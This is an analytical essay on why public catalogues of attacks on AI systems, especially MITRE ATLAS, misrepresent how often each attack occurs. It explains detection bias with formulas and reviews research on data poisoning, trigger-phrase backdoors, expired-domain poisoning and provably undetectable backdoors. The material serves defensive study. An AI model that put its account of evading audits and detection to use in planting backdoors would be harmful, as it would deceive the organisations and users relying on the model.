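# Selection effects and detection bias in the public record of attacks on AI systems

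## How an attack on an AI system gets into the public record

Attacks on AI systems are deliberate attempts to make one misbehave, to disrupt it, or to extract information that its owner wants to keep private. Outsiders learn about real attacks from the public record, which consists of all openly published accounts of them in catalogues, incident databases, company reports, papers and news. An attack reaches a catalogue only if somebody notices it, concludes that it was an attack and tells others, and somebody then files the account. Some kinds of attack are more likely than others to complete these steps, so the recorded attacks can differ systematically from all attacks. This difference is a selection effect, and the part of it that arises because people notice some kinds of attack more often than others is detection bias.

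Much of the vocabulary for the attacks comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) compiled for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In evasion, the attacker alters an input to a model already in use, such as the image of a stop sign, so that the model misjudges it. In poisoning, which usually comes earlier, the attacker tampers with the training data, the model, or reference documents that the system will later look up, so that the system misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small square of white pixels. Prompt injection is text that an attacker types into a chat window, or leaves in a document that a language model will process, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Model theft, which the taxonomy covers as "model extraction",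 means obtaining details of a model's architecture or parameters, for example by sending it queries. Attackers can also compromise the software platform on which a model runs. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies, but catalogues of attacks on AI systems include them.

Several of these attacks are designed to go unnoticed. Vassilev and colleagues note that the altered inputs used in evasion are often imperceptible to people. A backdoor's trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, because if it turned up by accident, the model would perform badly in normal operation and its users would grow suspicious.

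Several organisations collect accounts of attacks. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of attack techniques with case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes its move to monthly releases and a new process for outsiders to propose cases. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of all kinds of AI harm from contributors, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds such reports in the news. AI companies also publish threat reports about malicious activity on their own services, although much of that activity consists of people using AI to attack others. Defence test planners consult these records because they cannot test a system against every conceivable attack. In its manual on testing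 AI-enabled systems, the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) expects its operational testers to evaluate robustness against adversarial inputs, so someone has to choose which inputs to use. *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025) lists threat assessments among the materials that help set the scope of cyber testing during development. For its guide to cybersecurity risk in AI systems, DoD (2025) mapped threats to the phases of a system's life using expert interviews and published sources, and acknowledges that the guide "heavily relies on ATLAS".

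### The four stages

An attack has to be detected, recognized, disclosed and catalogued before anyone can count it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel for AI harms in general, with six filters instead of four stages. The two schemes correspond as follows.

| Stage | What has to happen | Filters in Mengesha and colleagues' funnel |
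|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that something is wrong | Detection |
| Recognition | Someone concludes that the anomaly was a deliberate attack on an AI component | Attribution |
| Disclosure | Someone who knows of the attack makes it public | Recording; disclosure and reporting |
| Cataloguing | An editor or a program adds the account to a catalogue | Capture; within scope |

Mengesha and colleagues use "attribution", which appears in the table, for the step at which people recognise a harm as an AI failure. Here the word has only its usual meaning in security work, which is identifying who carried out an attack. Recognising an attack is harder than recognising an accident, because the investigator has to establish intent as well as the involvement of AI.

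Attacks are easiest to detect when they cause a loss that someone can count. MITRE cites a case in ATLAS in which attackers deceived a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, causing losses of more than $77 million. People have much less reason to investigate when a manipulated input changes one decision among thousands and costs nobody an identifiable sum. Even if staff notice the wrong output, they may mistake it for an ordinary model error and correct or ignore it without recognizing the attack.

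Disclosure depends on whether the person who knows about an attack has a channel and a reason to use it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of security flaws. They found that 36% had no disclosure policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Where policies dealt with particular AI flaws, model extraction was in scope in 90% of cases, adversarial examples (the altered inputs used in evasion) in 80%, prompt injection in 71%, and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) in 27%. These figures concern flaws that outside researchers report, and a company that has suffered a real attack faces different incentives. Still, they make it doubtful that every kind of attack is equally likely to be disclosed.

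An attack can also be reported without becoming public. The EU AI Act requires providers of certain systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that those authorities have no mandate to publish the reports, and that California's law on frontier developers does not require public disclosure either. MITRE runs a website where organisations can submit AI incidents for protected sharing. CTID (2024), the MITRE centre that works with industry on threat-informed defence, deployed an incident-capture system with partners including Microsoft, Intel and JPMorgan Chase. Such arrangements may well inform the participants better than any public catalogue could, because the details stay among them.

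An attack that becomes public may still not be entered in a catalogue. A news story is already part of the public record in the wide sense, but people who calculate frequencies generally count catalogue entries. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database, it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors found incidents passively, by reading an article and then submitting it. The OECD monitor works from clusters of news articles, so it cannot include an attack that no journalist covered. Definitions also exclude some attacks. The AI Incident Database requires an alleged harm or near harm, so a backdoor that sits unused in a model may not qualify.

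Mengesha and colleagues list biases that operate along the funnel and "compound multiplicatively": visibility, detection, incentives to disclose, media interest, geography and language, and how well victims can make themselves heard. In their most visible example, a US chatbot's shocking output goes viral and draws a public statement from the company. At the other extreme, a lender somewhere English is not widely spoken uses a model that gives people lower credit scores because of where they live, and nobody identifies the pattern before the lender replaces the model. Some cases, such as terrorism-related incidents that authorities suppress for national security, fall in between because people detect and record them but then withhold them. Authorities would presumably also withhold records of attacks on military AI systems.

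### From attacks to records

The multiplication can be written out. For attacks of kind k in a given period, the expected number of recorded cases is

recorded cases of kind k = N_k × d_k × a_k × r_k × c_k

N_k is the number of attacks that took place. The term d_k is the detection probability, a_k the chance that someone recognises a detected attack as an attack, r_k the chance that someone discloses a recognised attack, and c_k the chance that a disclosed attack enters the catalogue. The inclusion probability, p_k, is the product of d_k, a_k, r_k and c_k.

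Each chance is conditional on the attack having passed the stage before. So a_k is the proportion of *detected* attacks that someone recognises, which may be quite different from the proportion of all attacks that someone would recognise if shown them. Because the chances are conditional, the formula does not require the stages to be independent. They almost certainly aren't, because an attack that causes a large loss is both easier to notice and harder to keep quiet. An analyst who multiplied a disclosure rate from one population of attacks by a detection rate from another could therefore get a badly wrong answer.

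The formula also assumes that every entry stands for one real attack, which is not always true. The OECD monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that later coverage of the same event can be recorded as a separate incident. ATLAS lists researchers' tests and demonstrations, which it labels "exercises", alongside real incidents. Exercises do not need to be detected or recognised, because the people who staged them knew about them from the start. Counting them as attacks would therefore overrepresent the techniques that researchers like to demonstrate.

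Many readers of a catalogue care less about totals than about technique frequency, the share of recorded cases in which a given technique appears. If each case involves a single technique, the formula gives

recorded share of k = true share of k × (p_k ÷ p̄)

where p̄ is the average inclusion probability over all attacks. If every technique has the same inclusion probability, the fraction equals one throughout and, chance aside, the recorded shares are correct. They are correct however incomplete the catalogue is. A record that captured one attack in a thousand would still give the right mix, provided that it captured one in a thousand of each kind. The individual stages need not match, since a technique that is hard to detect but almost always disclosed could end up with the same product as one that is easy to detect and usually hushed up. But there is no mechanism that would bring the products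 into line, and as soon as they differ, some of the recorded shares are wrong.

Suppose, hypothetically, that attackers carry out 1,000 prompt injections and 200 poisonings in a year. Each prompt injection has a 50% chance of detection, then 50% of recognition, 40% of disclosure and 50% of cataloguing. These multiply to an inclusion probability of 5%, which yields 50 records. Poisonings have only a 5% chance of detection but the same chances at the later stages, so their inclusion probability is 0.5%, which yields one record. The catalogue therefore has 50 prompt injections per poisoning when the true ratio is 5 to 1, and poisoning's share falls from about 17% of attacks to about 2% of records.

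The tenfold gap at the first stage carries through the other three unchanged. Smaller gaps can distort the catalogue more if they occur at every stage. Suppose instead that poisoning were half as likely as prompt injection to pass each of the four stages. No single difference would look dramatic, but together they would make poisoning one-sixteenth as likely as prompt injection to be included, and the expected ratio in the catalogue would be 80 to 1.

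A reader also can't tell from the catalogue alone how many attacks of each kind took place. One would also expect it to list 50 prompt injections and one poisoning if attackers had carried out only 20 poisonings and each had the same 5% chance of inclusion as a prompt injection. A planner in the first situation faces ten times as many poisonings as in this one, but has the same 51 records to go on.

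### Selection effects, detection bias and chance

In the example, detection bias causes all of the distortion, because the two kinds of attack differ only in d_k. Other selection effects arise after detection. Suppose victims of prompt injection and of poisoning noticed and recognised their attacks equally often, but lawyers advised silence more often after a poisoning. The record would again understate poisoning, and better detection tools would not correct it. Repairing the record therefore takes different measures depending on the cause, since better monitoring raises d_k, while reporting rules and legal protection act on r_k.

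Selection effects can also produce trends. If defenders doubled their chance of detecting poisonings from 0.05 to 0.10, the expected number of records would double without any more attacks. Cataloguing effort has a similar effect. Cunningham and Dotter report that the collaboration between MITRE and its industry partners helped add more than 20 case studies to ATLAS and widened its coverage of language models and AI agents, while new workflows made submission easier. That growth may reflect both more attacks and more thorough collection, and the count of new entries does not separate the two. Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw incident counts are generally ambiguous in this way because they combine how likely people are to report incidents, how much systems are used, and how often each use causes harm.

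Random error is a different problem, and more data would reduce it. In the invented example, each poisoning has a 0.5% chance of inclusion, so the catalogue would contain an average of one of the 200 poisonings per year. If each poisoning's inclusion is independent of the others, the catalogue will contain none in about 37% of such years and two or more in about 26%, which makes a single year's ratio unstable. With a hundred times as many attacks of both kinds, the catalogue would contain about 5,000 prompt injections and 100 poisonings, and the second figure would typically vary by only about 10 either way. The ratio would then be more stable, but it would be close to 50 to 1. To recover the true ratio of 5 to 1, an analyst would need evidence about the inclusion probabilities, which a longer list of recorded attacks does not provide.

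## What the catalogues contain

Most of the ATLAS case studies that can be checked are red-team demonstrations, in which people with no hostile purpose attack a system to find its weaknesses. Training companies nevertheless often present ATLAS as a collection of real attacks. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals", but it opens with a 2020 attack by Microsoft's own red team on an internal Microsoft service. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts 68 "real-world case studies", although it later mentions red-team demonstrations as well.

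### Incidents and exercises in ATLAS

Version 5.1.0 of MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, from November 2025, contains 42 case studies. MITRE classifies 11 of them, about a quarter, as incidents, meaning real events, and the other 31 as exercises. The last four entries are all exercises.

The catalogue had 33 cases in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and only one of the last nine entries in version 5.1.0 is an incident. A plot of total cases would therefore show a rise of more than a quarter in two months, nearly all of it due to researchers' demonstrations.

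ATLAS has grown since then. CyberDefenders counts 57 cases in the release that MITRE (2026) dated 27 May 2026. EC-Council gave the same number in an earlier copy of its article, then raised it to 68. Neither organisation divides its total by type, but the count for version 5.1.0 limits the possible split. If MITRE has kept the old cases and their labels, at least 31 of the 57 are exercises, a majority even if all 15 additions are real attacks. The 68 could include anywhere from 12 to 37 incidents.

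The lower limit is 12 because *AI Security Reference*, a database that reproduces ATLAS entries, lists the next numbered case as an incident. In that case, an unknown attacker used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building applications on the company's models. The overview *MITRE ATLAS* describes the purpose as command and control, which means sending instructions to compromised computers. The AI service seems to have been more a tool than a victim of the attack.

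The project's early *Case Studies Page* describes cases selected for their impact on production systems and to illustrate a range of attacks, attackers, kinds of machine learning and uses. It also asks contributors for attacks on commercial systems that they have published or have permission to share. CTID later described its additions as based on real attacks or realistic red-team exercises. These rules are sensible for a reference work, but they were not meant to produce a representative sample. An editor who wants range will prefer the first example of a rare technique to the tenth example of a common one. The chance that a disclosed attack enters the catalogue, c_k in the formula above, is then lower for common techniques, so the recorded shares are more even than the true ones.

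Exercises also change which techniques appear to be common. Prompt injection features in 13 of the 31 exercises in version 5.1.0 and in none of the 11 incidents, so its technique frequency is 31% across all cases and zero across the incidents. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often attackers use it. Two research groups, the blog Embrace the Red and the security company Zenity, carried out six of the 13 exercises, so the higher figure depends heavily on what a few people chose to investigate. The zero comes from only 11 cases. If prompt injection featured in a fifth of the incidents that could have entered the catalogue, 11 cases drawn independently would still include no prompt injection about 9% of the time.

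Evasion appears in 12 exercises and four incidents, a little over a third of each group. Tampering with training data or a model appears in five exercises and two incidents. MITRE files four more exercises under poisoning an assistant's reference documents, conversation or memory, and all four also use prompt injection.

The exercises have changed with researchers' interests and the systems available to them. Ten of the 11 exercises dated 2021 or earlier involve evasion, often of malware detectors. Of the 20 later exercises, two involve evasion and 13 involve prompt injection. Three of the four evasion incidents continued into 2021 or happened later, so this shift does not show that attackers have given up evasion.

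### The eleven incidents

MITRE gives the following details of the incidents in version 5.1.0.

| Incident | What was attacked | How it came to light | How long it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Shared malware samples from which security vendors' models learn | McAfee researchers looked into an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family | Not given, but many samples arrived within a short time |
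| Shanghai tax office, 2020 | Face recognition for verifying users of the tax system | Not given; a security team at Ant Group reported it | Began in 2018; end not given |
| Clearview AI, 2020 | Private code and data of a face recognition company | An outside researcher found a misconfigured server | Not given |
| Tay, 2016 | Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users | The chatbot posted offensive messages in public | Less than a day |
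| PyTorch, 2022 | Pre-release version of a machine learning library | The PyTorch project announced it; how it found out is not given | 25 to 30 December |
| ID.me, 2020 | Identity checks for unemployment benefits in California | ID.me and the state agency identified the fraud | October 2020 to December 2021 |
| ShadowRay, 2023 | Servers running Ray, a framework for large AI workloads | Researchers at Oligo found compromised servers | At least seven months |
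| LLM jacking, 2024 | Cloud accounts with access to language models | Researchers at Sysdig discovered the use of stolen credentials | Not given; attacks of this kind continued in April 2025 |
| Malicious Hugging Face models, 2025 | Users of a public repository of models | Researchers at ReversingLabs found malware in two models | Not given |
| Phishing pages, 2022 | Commercial detector of fake login pages | Altered logos turned up in the detector's logs | Not given |
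| ProKYC, 2024 | Identity checks at financial companies | Researchers at Cato identified a deepfake tool on sale to criminals | Not given |

Only VirusTotal and Tay are cases of poisoning, and both had conspicuous effects. Four incidents are cases of evasion: the Shanghai fraud, ID.me, the phishing pages and ProKYC. No incident involves a backdoor in a model.

The remaining five involve a misconfigured server, a malicious software package, an interface without authentication, stolen credentials and malware inside model files. Any of these could have happened to a company that used no AI. They belong in ATLAS because the code, computing power or accounts at risk served AI systems, but they don't show how often attackers manipulate what a model has learned or how it judges an input.

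Outside researchers, mostly at security companies, revealed at least six of the 11: VirusTotal, Clearview, ShadowRay, LLM jacking, the Hugging Face models and ProKYC. The record therefore depends on what such researchers look for and what data they have. Sysdig, for example, worked from the activity logs of Amazon's cloud service. Those logs can show that somebody is using a stolen account, but they would be little help in finding a few altered examples in a training set.

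MITRE indicates the attack's duration for only four incidents, ranging from less than a day to more than a year. Long attacks may be overrepresented, since investigators have many more chances to notice an intruder who stays on a server for seven months than one who leaves after an afternoon.

### What counts as an incident

The two labels do not cleanly separate criminals from researchers. MITRE calls the Clearview case an incident but names researchers at the security firm spiderSilk as the actor. One of them found that anyone could register an account on Clearview's code repository, and used credentials stored there to reach further files. MITRE describes the harm as a possibility, saying intruders could have downloaded training data and compromised future releases of the software.

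MITRE classifies a very similar discovery by the security company Trend Micro as an exercise. Trend Micro's researchers found more than 8,000 private container registries, which are stores of packaged software, exposed on the internet. About 70% also allowed outsiders to change the contents. The researchers extracted 1,453 different AI models from the packages, and MITRE again describes what an attacker could have done with them. The reason for classifying the two cases differently is unclear.

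ProKYC is a real tool that criminals could buy, but MITRE explains how a "bad actor could use" it without describing a particular fraud. Counting only specific attacks by malicious actors would exclude ProKYC and Clearview, leaving nine incidents. Also requiring evidence that the attack reached a victim would leave seven. It would exclude the Hugging Face models, because MITRE does not report that any user loaded them, and the phishing pages, which fooled one component of the detector but not the others.

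Some exercises, however, involved members of the public. Researchers noticed that ChatGPT recommended a software package that did not exist, so they published an empty package under that name and recorded more than 30,000 downloads. MITRE labels this an exercise, but the AI Incident Database lists it as incident 731. In another exercise, a researcher created accounts on Hugging Face in the names of real companies. Employees of those companies joined and uploaded private models, to which the researcher had full access. The targets in both cases were as real as those in most of the incidents. The cases count as exercises because the people behind them meant no harm.

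Some events appear in more than one catalogue. MITRE's entries for Tay, LLM jacking and ProKYC all refer to entries in the AI Incident Database, so adding the two catalogues' totals would count these events twice unless somebody matched the entries by hand.

### The maturity labels

Since September 2025 MITRE has also graded each technique by the evidence that it works. MITRE defines three levels of "technique maturity":

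- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** the technique has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used the technique in a real-world incident.

Cunningham and Dotter report that visitors to the ATLAS website can now filter techniques by these labels. The main techniques for poisoning, backdoors and evasion had the following labels in version 5.1.0.

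| Label | Poisoning and backdoors | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Realized | Poison Training Data; Manipulate AI Model; Embed Malware; Publish Poisoned Models; AI Supply Chain Compromise through data or a model | Evade AI Model; Craft Adversarial Data; Manual Modification; Generate Deepfakes |
| Demonstrated | Publish Poisoned Datasets; Poison AI Model; Modify AI Model Architecture; Insert Backdoor Trigger; Erode Dataset Integrity; RAG Poisoning (of reference documents); AI Agent Context Poisoning | White-Box Optimization; Black-Box Optimization; Black-Box Transfer; Physical Countermeasures |
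| Feasible | None | None |

A technique counts as realized after one known use, so the label doesn't show how often it has been used. MITRE maps only two incidents to Poison Training Data, VirusTotal and Tay (2016), and the label would be the same if there had been only one such attack or a thousand.

In some cases the published evidence is weaker than the label suggests. The only incident mapped to Publish Poisoned Models is the Hugging Face case, in which the attackers added malware to model files. MITRE does not report that they changed anything the models had learned. The only incident mapped to supply chain compromise through a model is ShadowRay, where MITRE writes that stolen credentials "could allow" the attackers to replace an organisation's models. MITRE may know of other uses that it has not written up. Still, in none of the 11 incidents does it document an attacker altering a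 model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine the model's behaviour. MITRE labels Poison AI Model, the technique that covers this directly, only as demonstrated.

If a technique is not labelled realized, attackers may never have used it, or they may have used it without being found out. In the invented example above, 200 poisonings a year left no record in about 37% of years. With 20 poisonings a year, about 90% of years would have no record. A technique could remain at "demonstrated" for years while attackers were using it regularly. This is a particular concern for Insert Backdoor Trigger, because triggers are rare by design.

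The evasion labels can be read in the same two ways. Manual Modification, in which the attacker alters an input by hand through trial and error, is labelled realized because of the phishing pages. The three techniques that use an algorithm to find the alteration are all labelled only demonstrated. In white-box optimization, the algorithm has full access to the target model. In black-box optimization, it can only send queries to the target. In black-box transfer, it works on a substitute model, and the attacker then tries the result on the target. Real attackers may well prefer simple methods that work, but an input that an algorithm has altered very slightly may also be harder to spot in a log than a blurred or stretched logo. The labels are not enough to decide between these explanations.

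Labels can also depend on where MITRE files a case. MITRE has two entries for copying a model by querying it repeatedly and training another model on the answers, and describes the procedure in almost identical words. Train Proxy via Replication covers copying as preparation for a further attack and is labelled demonstrated, while Extract AI Model covers copying as theft and is labelled feasible. In one of the exercises, researchers at Berkeley copied commercial translation services this way, and MITRE writes that they demonstrated that an adversary could steal a model. But MITRE filed the copying under the first entry, and the second is still labelled feasible.

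### Narrower and broader counts

Other researchers have reached very different totals. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report from Georgetown and Stanford universities, found that as of September 2022 only one case in the wild, Tay, matched a standard adversarial machine learning attack. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected ones and counted 32 AI security incidents.

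Later incidents explain only part of the difference between one case and the 11 in ATLAS. Five of the 11 had taken place by September 2022: Tay, VirusTotal, the Shanghai fraud, Clearview and ID.me. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the words "standard adversarial machine learning attack". Nobody manipulated a model in the Clearview case. In Shanghai the fraudsters fed animated photographs to a face recognition system, and the ID.me fraudster wore wigs to match his forged licences. MITRE counts both as evasion because an AI system accepted a false identity. A stricter reader could call them identity fraud that happened to pass through an automated check.

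The VirusTotal case is harder to exclude. Somebody uploaded many altered versions of one ransomware program, and several security vendors began to classify the files as that ransomware even though most of the files would not run. MITRE concludes that the samples poisoned the training data for the vendors' models. However, it lists the actor as unknown and gives no motive, so a reader can accept the whole account and still doubt that anyone intended to poison a model.

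The collection by Grosse and colleagues is larger because it covers AI security incidents in general, many of which stemmed from failures to follow established security practice. The server and credential cases in ATLAS would easily fit such a collection, but hardly any would meet the standard that Musser and colleagues applied. Gathering new accounts also adds previously unpublished cases.

The broad definition better suits an organisation that wants to know what goes wrong at companies using AI, while someone who wants to know whether attackers use the methods in the research literature needs the narrow one. Calculating a base rate from either total requires deciding what to count. Dividing the two totals by the same number of AI systems would give one rate 32 times as high as the other, even before allowing for unrecorded attacks.

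## Why poisoning and backdoors are seldom detected

A backdoored model gives ordinary answers to ordinary inputs, so the people who test and use it have little reason to suspect anything. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a simple example. A small language model answers questions about capital cities and ignores wrong suggestions from users. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. If the same question begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees that the capital is Quito. Once installed, a backdoor of this kind works nearly every time the phrase is used, while accuracy on questions without the phrase stays at about 88%. A tester who doesn't know the phrase therefore sees the accuracy of a clean model.

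Longer tests help only if they happen to include the trigger. Suppose the trigger appears by chance in one of every million ordinary inputs. A test of 10,000 such inputs would then have about a 1% chance of including it. Even if the test did include it, the tester would see just one more wrong answer on top of the 1,200 or so that a model with 88% accuracy gives anyway.

*PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, showed how little a targeted change can affect a benchmark score. They altered GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter away from EleutherAI's. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a test about toxic language is unlikely to mention moon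 landings, and they report no other benchmark. The altered model also needed no secret trigger, so anyone who asked the right question could have caught it, but a tester would have had to think of that question among all the facts an attacker might change. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Huynh and Hardouin publicly admitted that the model was malicious, an admission a real attacker would not have made.

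### Distance between cause and effect

The damage may appear months after the tampering, at a different organisation. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten large datasets that consist of links to images, usually with captions. Model developers download the images from the original websites, sometimes years after the dataset's maker listed them. Collecting one of the datasets, COYO-700M, took nearly a year, and some of the listed websites had expired before its release. Other people build smaller datasets from the large ones. A developer may train a model on one of these, a second company may adapt the model, and a third may put it into a product. If the product misbehaves, an investigator has to trace the problem back through every step, and may be unable to obtain the same images because a website can send different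 files at different times.

Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this by taking over expired websites. For $60, they could have poisoned 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, and all ten datasets they examined had the same weakness. They bought some of the sites, served no images from them, and in six months counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a simulation, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M. The model trained on the altered dataset misclassified a chosen image in 60% of trials. MITRE ATLAS lists this work as an exercise.

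They also described an attack on datasets made from Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism there within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the site, and an edit made just before a copy is taken stays in that copy permanently. The volunteer who removes the edit detects the tampering but has no reason to connect it with an AI system, so it isn't recognized as an attack on one.

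### A fixed number of poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that it takes about the same number of poisoned documents to backdoor a large model as a small one. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make very large models hard to poison. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

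The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The team saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts an existing model. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

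These results may not carry over to every model or every backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested no models above 13 billion parameters, and a backdoor that makes an AI agent take particular harmful actions might need more examples than one that simply makes a model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first phase of training survives the later phases that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, with a trigger that made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Earlier work by Anthropic, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites, found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, but those backdoors had not been planted during the first phase. If later training does remove a backdoor, the attack fails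 without any visible problem, so the public record is still likely to miss it.

### The chance that an audit finds the poison

An auditor could inspect the training data instead of the model. Suppose the auditor draws n items at random from a large dataset in which a fraction ε is poisoned. Each item is clean with probability 1 − ε, so all n are clean with probability (1 − ε)^n. The chance of drawing at least one poisoned item is therefore

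chance of drawing poison = 1 − (1 − ε)^n

Carlini and colleagues could have poisoned 0.01% of a training dataset for $60. At that rate, a random audit of 1,000 items has only a 9.5% chance of including any poisoned items, and an audit of 10,000 has a 63% chance. To reach 95%, an auditor would have to inspect about 30,000 items, which would take 250 hours at half a minute each.

The auditor also has to recognize a poisoned item as suspicious. If the auditor recognizes each one independently with probability s, the chance of finding any in the sample becomes 1 − (1 − sε)^n. An auditor who recognizes one in ten therefore needs about ten times as many items to have the same chance of finding one as an auditor who recognizes them all.

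| Items inspected | Chance of finding poison if the auditor spots every poisoned item | Chance if the auditor spots one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 300,000 | more than 99.9% | 95% |

The last column rests on the optimistic assumption that auditors have an independent one-in-ten chance of recognizing each poisoned item they examine. But the items in a single attack may all resemble each other. If auditors can recognize the poisoned items in only one attack out of ten, a larger sample cannot raise their overall chance of success above 10%.

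In some cases, the training data behind a backdoor may contain no harmful examples for an auditor to find. Schneier (2026), in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, quotes researchers who trained a model only on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the malevolent goals of the bad Terminator. The researchers conclude that filtering out suspicious data may not prevent such behaviour.

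When the number of poisoned documents is fixed, auditing also gets harder as datasets grow. If clean and poisoned documents had the same average length, the training set for the 13-billion-parameter model would contain about 155 million documents, of which 250 were poisoned. An auditor would need a random sample of about 1.9 million to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned document. For the 600-million-parameter model, the sample would be about 86,000. Both samples are about 1.2% of the dataset, so the auditor's work grows in proportion to the dataset, even though the attacker still needs only 250 documents.

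Random sampling is a poor way to look for this poison. The 250 documents all contain the same trigger followed by a long run of random word fragments, so a program that searched the full dataset for gibberish would probably find many of them. It would be less useful against poisoned documents written in normal prose.

Carlini and colleagues searched for websites that had changed both owners and images since a dataset's release. In an older dataset of about three million images, they compared images by visual similarity and found one suspicious site, which belonged to a domain speculator and returned advertisements. In LAION-400M, 4.2 million of the 5.6 million websites had changed at least one image by August 2022, and 183 million images had changed in all. The team inspected a few thousand sites, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. This is good evidence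 against a large and careless attack, but they inspected only about one in a thousand of the changed sites, so they could easily have missed a small attack.

### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

If the attacker trains the model, even the most thorough audit of the data may be useless. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor and then sell applicants advice on which minor details to change so that the model always approves them. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, and they proved that such backdoors exist in two settings.

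In the black-box setting, the bank can send the model inputs and see its outputs but cannot look inside. The result for this setting applies to any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model changes its answer only when the input contains a valid signature, hidden in small details. To find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ, the bank would in effect have to forge a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, forging one is computationally infeasible, so no realistic amount of testing will reveal the backdoor. The proof does not cover a bank that can examine the model's internal workings.

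In the white-box setting, the bank has the full model and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectability in this setting only for two simple kinds of model, those using random Fourier features and certain neural networks with one hidden layer. Training either kind starts with random numbers. The attacker follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data but secretly replaces those numbers with chosen ones that look random. Each proof assumes that a particular problem has no efficient solution. For random Fourier features, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, whose difficulty rests on that of problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For the neural networks, it is sparse PCA, which involves finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

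Later work extends these results. Khilar cites one proof for already-trained image-recognition networks, and another for a class of deep networks in which even an auditor with unlimited computing power would fail to detect the backdoor. But in all of these results, the attacker constructs the model's weights. Someone who can only slip bad examples into another organisation's data has much less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues think such poisoning would probably leave detectable traces.

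*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) makes a related argument about the rule that decides which inputs trigger a backdoor. If the attacker installs the rule only through the labels on poisoned examples, the training procedure has to learn the rule from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure to learn it too. The attacker cannot use this method to install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

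This is reassuring mainly for defenders who already know they have been attacked. Kaneko's defender starts with examples of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor, which might come from red-team tests or an investigation after an incident. An organisation that has noticed nothing has no such examples. The result is about reconstructing the backdoor's rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists.

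### Tay and VirusTotal

The two poisoning incidents in ATLAS were much easier to notice. According to MITRE ATLAS, users of the message board 4chan joined a coordinated effort to send abusive messages to Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, and it began to post similar ones in public. The attack needed no trigger. Its effect appeared hours later on the same website, and Microsoft could see both the messages sent to Tay and the posts that followed.

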